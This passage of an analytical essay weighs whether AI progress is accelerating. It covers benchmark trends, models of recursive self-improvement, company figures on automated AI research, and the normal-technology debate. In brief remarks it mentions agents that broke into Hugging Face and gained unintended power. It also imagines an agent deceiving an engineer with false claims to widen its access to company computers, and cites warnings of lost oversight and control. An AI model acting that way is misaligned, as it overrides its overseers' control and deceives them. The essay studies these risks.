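But the logistic curves in Epoch's index imply that scores rise slowly near zero, then quickly, then slowly again. On such a curve, the odds of success double at regular intervals. The odds were 1 to 199 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5, so they doubled roughly every 26 days. At that rate, Astra should have scored about 56%, and its actual score was only eleven days ahead of the trend. Two earlier results are too few to establish either trend, and a score on this test only approximates a chance of success. Still, whether the three scores show a large jump or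 almost none depends on which trend is assumed.

ARC Prize's observations help explain the steep rise. Its researchers found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so results are close to all or nothing. They had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after learning to win. In the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore turn failure into success on a whole group of games.

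ARC Prize nevertheless called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Broader measures do not support such a strong description. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts Astra at 166 on the Capabilities Index, leading on mathematics but not on software engineering. A trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would reach 165 in early September 2026, so Astra was about a month ahead of the trend.

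Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, placed Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap depends on the choice of tests, since Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points on an older version of the index, according to a company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. I would therefore say that Astra made a jump in learning unfamiliar games but is roughly on trend in general ability.

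The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra had reached it, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

### How general is the acceleration?

The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to training by trial and reward because computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, such as giving good advice.

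Its fourth measure, from the programming test WeirdML V2, somewhat supports this doubt. The test allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress followed a single straight line, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

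High scores can also come from having seen the questions before. *Brain in a Vat* notes that training data taken from the internet may include the tests, so a model might reproduce an answer it couldn't work out. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test, but 39% on a version built from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. The newer questions may have been harder, but the gap is a good reason to trust scores on new questions more than scores on old ones.

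The faster trend may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to developers spending more on training by trial and reward. It expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets. A company can quite easily increase such spending tenfold when it is 1% of the budget, but not when it is 50%.

The latest evidence points the other way, at least at one company. Globaia reports that METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. This would be another faster trend rather than a step. METR also cautioned that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. The benchmark trend in the assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index and includes unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

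## Whether AI that does AI research would break the trend

A company can improve its AI faster by buying more chips, hiring more people or getting more help from the AI it already has. The help from AI matters most to the argument about speed because better AI speeds up research, which produces even better AI. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), this loop is why many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did.

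I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's idea depends on repeated improvement. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

### A chain reaction of improvements

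Suppose researchers improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system then finds *k* further units of improvement. Those lead to *k*² more, then *k*³, and the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

| *k* | Size of the gain in round 20 | Total of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | No limit |

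If *k* is below 1, the loop multiplies the original gain and then dies out, but if *k* stays at 1 or above, the gains never die out. So the argument about speed can have a threshold without relying on the comparison between humans and other apes.

Yudkowsky says the main question is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI system gains when it applies that ability to improving itself. His comparison with the first nuclear reactor fits the model directly, where *k* is the average number of atoms that each splitting atom causes to split.

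A reactor also shows that the length of each round matters. Slightly under 1% of the neutrons come out late, some by many seconds, and this slows the reaction enough for operators to control it. In AI, if *k* were 1.1, the gains would double about every seven rounds. That would take seven years if each round took a year, but seven weeks if each took a week.

Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In the model, *k* should pass through 0.3 and 0.6 on its way to 1, and people would see progress speed up well before *k* reached 1. But the warning could be short. If *k* rose from 0.5 by 0.1 a year, the total gain from each original unit would go from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 and then have no limit, with most of the acceleration in the last two years.

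Christiano no longer finds a gradual start very reassuring. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### What could hold the loop back

Good's conclusion does not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. In the simple model, *k* would fall as the easy improvements ran out. If it started at 1.2 and fell by 10% every round, the gains would grow for two rounds and then shrink, and their total would be about eight times the original improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary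 acceleration a growth spurt.

AI agents seem to find the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. The robot would pick a lot of fruit on its first day and very little on its tenth, unless someone gave it a longer arm. A better AI model might be that longer arm, so the comparison does not rule out a lasting acceleration.

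Any part of the work that AI cannot speed up also limits the overall gain. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a million times as efficient still leaves just over 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Human work can be the limit too. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

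Computing power may be the most important limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company added five million AI researchers to 5,000 human ones without buying more chips, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and running the AI researchers would reduce that further.

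Good researchers can partly make up for this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses changes in prices to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

Some better algorithms also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which even a tenfold improvement in algorithms would add nothing to AI's capabilities until the company had more computing power. They think past progress may have favoured large computers partly because companies kept buying them, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ideas.

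### How Davidson models these limits

Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take over most jobs within a few years of starting to do so, builds these limits into his models. In his 2023 model, AI takes over research tasks one after another as training runs grow, and the tasks that still need people slow the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one part of the economy helps research in others.

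Their model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, better software helps researchers improve software and other products. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Several loops can therefore be strong enough together even if each is too weak alone. For example, if better algorithms returned 0.6 of each gain, extra training chips and data bought with the proceeds returned 0.3, and extra chips for research returned 0.2, together they would return 1.1 times each gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, though AI companies already use higher revenue to buy more chips.

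In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of work elsewhere. Within six years, growth reaches a singularity, where it becomes mathematically infinite. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and people who expect a slower change usually doubt that it will be met.

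Ord thinks a singularity is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time each round takes would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into two years. But if no round could take less than a month, a thousand rounds would take more than 80 years. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so avoiding a singularity would not guarantee much time to react.

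### What the AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, meaning that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

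Anthropic based the 26% figure on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

A 26% share is also a poor measure of speed. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. The effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled need not contradict this, since extra chips and staff can also speed up progress.

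OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

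These numbers measure how much the researchers use AI, not how much they discover. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than the individual measures suggest, partly because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

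AI may be closer to human researchers in making research decisions than OpenAI's usage figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models. If the result holds up outside Anthropic, the need for human judgement may limit AI research less than many people expect.

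Ramez Naam remains sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's analysis of its own researchers' requests found that success rates generally rose between January and July, so whether progress looks flat depends on which tasks we look at. But OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

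Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If agents write longer or less useful code than people do, the true gain is smaller.

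Direct tests of research ability have also become less useful because models pass most of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to estimate whether the loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They break it into three links, which multiply together to give the equivalent of *k*:

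- how much better algorithms become when research effort increases
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable

They assume that a 1% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch's data suggest that AI gains about 6.5 points on the Capabilities Index when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point increased research effort by at least 15%. A 15% increase in research would then make algorithms about 15% more efficient. That would raise the index by about one point, which would increase research by another 15%.

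The remaining link, between a model's score and its users' productivity, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start, their productivity rose 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

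| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | *k* | Total gain from each original unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 |

Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Even a loop that is not self-sustaining can change the trend. If *k* stayed at 0.56 while companies kept adding people and chips at the usual rate, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help.

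The 9% figure is also an average, so the most recent gains could be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published the data needed to rule this out. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the agents had recently become much more valuable.

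### What full automation might do

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper about what could happen once AI does all AI research. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. A summary of the same title from GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. This is a lower bar than the one set by Cunningham and colleagues, who require capabilities to become infinite in finite time.

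Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automating their research could add the equivalent of millions more. The effect depends on how much progress extra research effort brings. Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the Hinton paper's central estimates of this return run from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI. With full automation and returns in that range, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

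This forecast is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak today, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect of AI that does part of the research, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all of it. But Cunningham and colleagues also assumed a return to research of 1, whereas Chan and colleagues' figure is 1.9. At 1.9, the loop would be strong enough if an extra point on the index added about 8% to research effort, and the estimate based on Anthropic's survey is already 9%.

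The higher returns may not last under automation. In recent years, companies have increased their staff and computing power together, so some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers may come from extra chips. Millions of AI researchers with the same number of chips would then achieve less than the historical figures imply. Davidson is also one of the paper's authors, so its agreement with his model is not independent support. He and his co-authors accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports.

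Forecasts of full automation vary too. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls such a system "not inevitable". In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while expert forecasters gave 8%. Clark's forecast was about automation and the survey question was about acceleration, so the two are compatible.

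Automated research would also make AI less like a tool. Today, people decide which AI systems get successors and what those successors are like. GovAI warns that people might have little or no oversight of research done by AI systems alone. Unlike any domestic animal, the systems would then control much of what their successors inherit.

Even a self-sustaining loop might mostly speed up AI's progress on work that computers can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then improve sharply at mathematics and software without a similar rise in economic output. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn efficiently from experience while people use them, which could improve their work in almost every field.

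## The case that AI will spread slowly like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because a new method has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that each stage has its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
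|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and a habit of crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | An AI code editor | Mistakes in real use are expensive, so products improve slowly |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn a tool and change their habits |
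| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms adapt | Extreme personalisation | Institutions are hard to reform |

Suppose the four stages take two, three, five and twenty years, or 30 in total. If AI made the first stage, invention, instantaneous, its full effect would still take 28 years to arrive. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast the methods improve. The argument would fail if AI also shortened the later stages, and much of the dispute is about whether AI can do that.

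### Forty years of electric factories

Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor gained little.

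The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. The new factories gave workers more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. It took experiments across many industries to find the best arrangement.

A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot but changes no other procedure is in roughly the position of the owner who replaced only the engine. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add a difficulty that was smaller for early electricity. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work, so AI often speeds up something that was not causing the delay. Regulation can keep the real bottleneck in place for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

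Electrification is only one case, and AI differs from it in ways that could shorten the delay. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, while people can use a new AI model on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one delay, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. New companies also have no old layout to replace, and an AI system can at least draft a plan for a better factory, which a motor could not do.

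The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes this last point much further. The group, which published the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI companies to build superintelligence and then use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The comparison with electricity would then fail, but only if superintelligence arrives first, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will.

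### Capable agents that people cannot rely on

Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between an invention and a useful product the capability-reliability gap. AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Good test results can mislead, as they did with a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

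*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers had agents attempt each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the agents' software tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

One of their measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, so it scores 0.04. An employer could give the consistent agent its 60 tasks and give people the rest, but someone would have to check everything the other agent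 did.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Newer models predict more accurately whether they will succeed, and they break fewer rules. But they still often fail when they repeat a task they have just completed, and many do worse when someone rephrases a request.

This supports the normal-technology view, with some reservations. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, and it covers only two sets of tasks. Consistency also has to rise as agents approach perfect success. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at every task scores 0.81 for consistency, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 0.96. The gap may therefore close as agents improve.

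Unreliable AI can also spread quickly if people check its work. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why programmers adopted AI assistants so widely. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant, but few businesses could let it issue refunds without supervision.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

The two sides disagree even about what has already happened. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, according to a study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, these estimates imply that an hour of work with AI produced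 about 25% more than an hour without it, so the effect on the economy was small because people used AI for so little of their work.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes a similar point about ChatGPT's early growth. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to gain the next 100 million. Growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about eight million once curious people had tried it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day.

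The AI Futures Project replies that how fast AI spreads depends on its boldest users rather than its most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot for advice today without telling anyone. The group cites surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also objects to measuring AI's value by hours of use, because Amazon has changed shopping even though the average person spends only minutes a week on it. The group suggests a simpler measure, the amount people will pay for AI, which has grown unusually fast.

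Surveys of doctors show that such percentages are weak evidence of how fast AI is spreading. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The results date from about the same time, so growth cannot explain the difference. "Used" might mean once or every day, and the studies may have surveyed different kinds of doctors.

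The history of reasoning models in ChatGPT also provides evidence for both sides. They were hardly used for a year, which looks like slow diffusion. But then GPT-5 began selecting a reasoning model automatically when a question needed one, and use rose dramatically. ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything to get the benefit, whereas factory owners had to rebuild to benefit from electricity.

Most of these figures come from 2024 and 2025, before agents could do hours of work alone. The best evidence of fast adoption since then comes from AI companies. OpenAI's researchers, for example, already use agents heavily. Few regulations slow AI companies down, and their staff are skilled users. The AI Futures Project lists these companies, along with governments and armed forces, as the adopters that matter most.

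Even there, some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor predict have appeared. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how many useful products reach customers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. But it only partly counters the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends on AI speeding up research inside a few companies, regardless of how it affects work elsewhere.

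### What the authors now say

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. They found this strange, because their forecast is about how AI spreads, and the quality of one model neither supports nor refutes it. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

In a footnote, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* admits that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. This is compatible with the guide's claim that its framework would still apply if AI improved itself, but it makes progress in automated research more relevant to the guide's view than that claim suggests.

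By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced STABL, a research organisation that will regularly test whether agents can do open-ended AI research (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In a first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers agents wrote. The founders call advanced AI "transformative" but still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast it spreads.

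Kapoor and colleagues also want to speed up that change. AI may discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, for example, so they ask how regulators could run trials more efficiently. Their forecast therefore depends partly on whether such reforms happen. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to take decades, but the kind of reforms he wants would shorten that time.

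Yascha Mounk, the interviewer, also questioned calling AI "normal", because anything on the scale of electricity seemed rather abnormal to him. Narayanan uses the word to mean that AI's effects will pass through the same bottlenecks as those of earlier technologies.

### Does human power come from brains or tools?

Slow diffusion would give people time, but it would not keep AI under control once it had spread. To explain how people could keep control, Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their ancestors before modern technology, yet they can alter the climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

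This fits the history of human power, much of which came from farming and industry after brains had stopped growing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will not be helpless against more capable machines, because people can use capable machines too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps, in which capable AI systems first gain power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent, so they try to give AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that efforts should concentrate on preventing the first step, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires.

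The argument from history is incomplete because, until now, tools could not use other tools. Technology has always added to human power because only humans could build on it. A chimpanzee, for example, gains nothing from a library. But AI agents can write programs, run them and combine them with other people's software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained power that nobody meant to give them. If machines can use technology as well as people can, the history of technology no longer gives us reason to expect people to remain more powerful than machines.

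The claim that people working with AI can match AI alone also doesn't show that people would stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person with a strong program can hardly do better than play whatever move the program chooses. The pair plays as well as the program, but the person contributes nothing. If the same happened in business or war, people with AI would still match AI alone, but they would no longer be making the decisions.

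Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. Where people need superhuman speed for another task, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they can build a narrow automatic tool and stay in control of the overall system. In many other tasks, randomness in the world limits performance, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to that limit. They give forecasting and persuasion as examples, which makes this part of their view unusually easy to test.

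### An AI wins a forecasting tournament

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting "geopolitical events (say elections)". They were most confident that this would hold for teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

The AI Futures Project saw no reason to put the limit on forecasting accuracy at the human level. Forecasters had improved greatly within a generation, as researchers identified unusually accurate "superforecasters" and found better ways to combine their predictions. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as accurate as forecasters could get. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit moves as data and training improve. They claimed only that forecasting needs little computation, so a good team with simple tools can get nearly all the achievable accuracy.

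In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is a high standard, because an earlier study had found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

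None of these results clearly refutes the prediction. Parity means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is not the same as outperforming. The cup also covered more than geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists questions on limits to data-centre construction, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent oil.

Luck can also affect the results of a single tournament. If all the entrants were equally skilled and half were AIs, AIs would have an even chance of taking at least three of the top five places. If only a tenth were AIs, the chance would be under 1%. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches.

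Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites experts who thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts. These estimate how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock-market crash.

The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed would matter little in forecasting. But *Telling the Future* calls speed and capacity AI's main advantage, because human forecasters often rely on judgement when they don't have time for analysis. An AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic.

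It is also unclear which tools the human side may use. A team that could consult the winning AI would match it by copying its answers, just as a chess player could match an engine by copying its moves. A fair test would need many geopolitical questions, an organised team of trained people and an agreed list of simple tools. AI would have to beat the team by a clear margin to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

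### AI against champion debaters

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The largest relevant test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included four world-champion debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

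In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something else.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Time per reply | Rise in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 |
| The same group after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 |
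| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 13.9 |

No individual debater or member of the public in the first two studies had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

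But people give up nothing by changing an opinion, so these experiments do not test the prediction. The final experiment came closer to testing it, because participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor questioned this kind of test before Hackenburg and colleagues ran theirs. In a 2025 essay, they discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation does not show that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly to a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment shows that AI can beat trained people at getting others to act, but not that it can get them to act against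 their own interests. The strictest test would involve persuading people to harm themselves, so researchers could hardly run it.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in a text chat with a stranger who wanted to change their mind.

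The prediction therefore stands as written, but it doesn't cover some of the persuasion that matters most for control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI will be much easier to control if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded fear. An agent trying to get wider access to a company's computers would only need to convince an engineer that the request was harmless, not persuade her to act against her own interests. It could make dozens of claims in support of a false case faster than she could check them.

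## How each view would have us prepare

Some preparations for AI have to be in place before a problem starts, while people can work out others as problems arise. Which preparations must come first depends on whether AI stays a tool and on how fast it improves, so there are four cases to plan for.

| If AI is | What must be ready beforehand | What people can learn on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that improves gradually | Ways to notice harm, and institutions able to respond | Rules for each industry, retraining, how to share the gains |
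| A tool that improves suddenly | Income support, defences against misuse, limits on any one owner's power | Which new uses to allow |
| Like a species, and gradual | Outside inspection, and the ability to withdraw AI from important work | How to give AI systems safe goals, and how far to trust them |
| Like a species, and sudden | Tested safeguards, agreed limits on development, ways to check that rivals keep to them | Very little |

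Nobody knows which row describes the future, and a policy that suits one row can do harm in another.

### A tool that improves gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor plan for this case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They recommend resilience, which means acting early to limit the damage from harms and speed up recovery, without having to predict which harms will come. For example, automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, whether the cause is a faulty program, an attack or a panic.

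They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government and making developers disclose more
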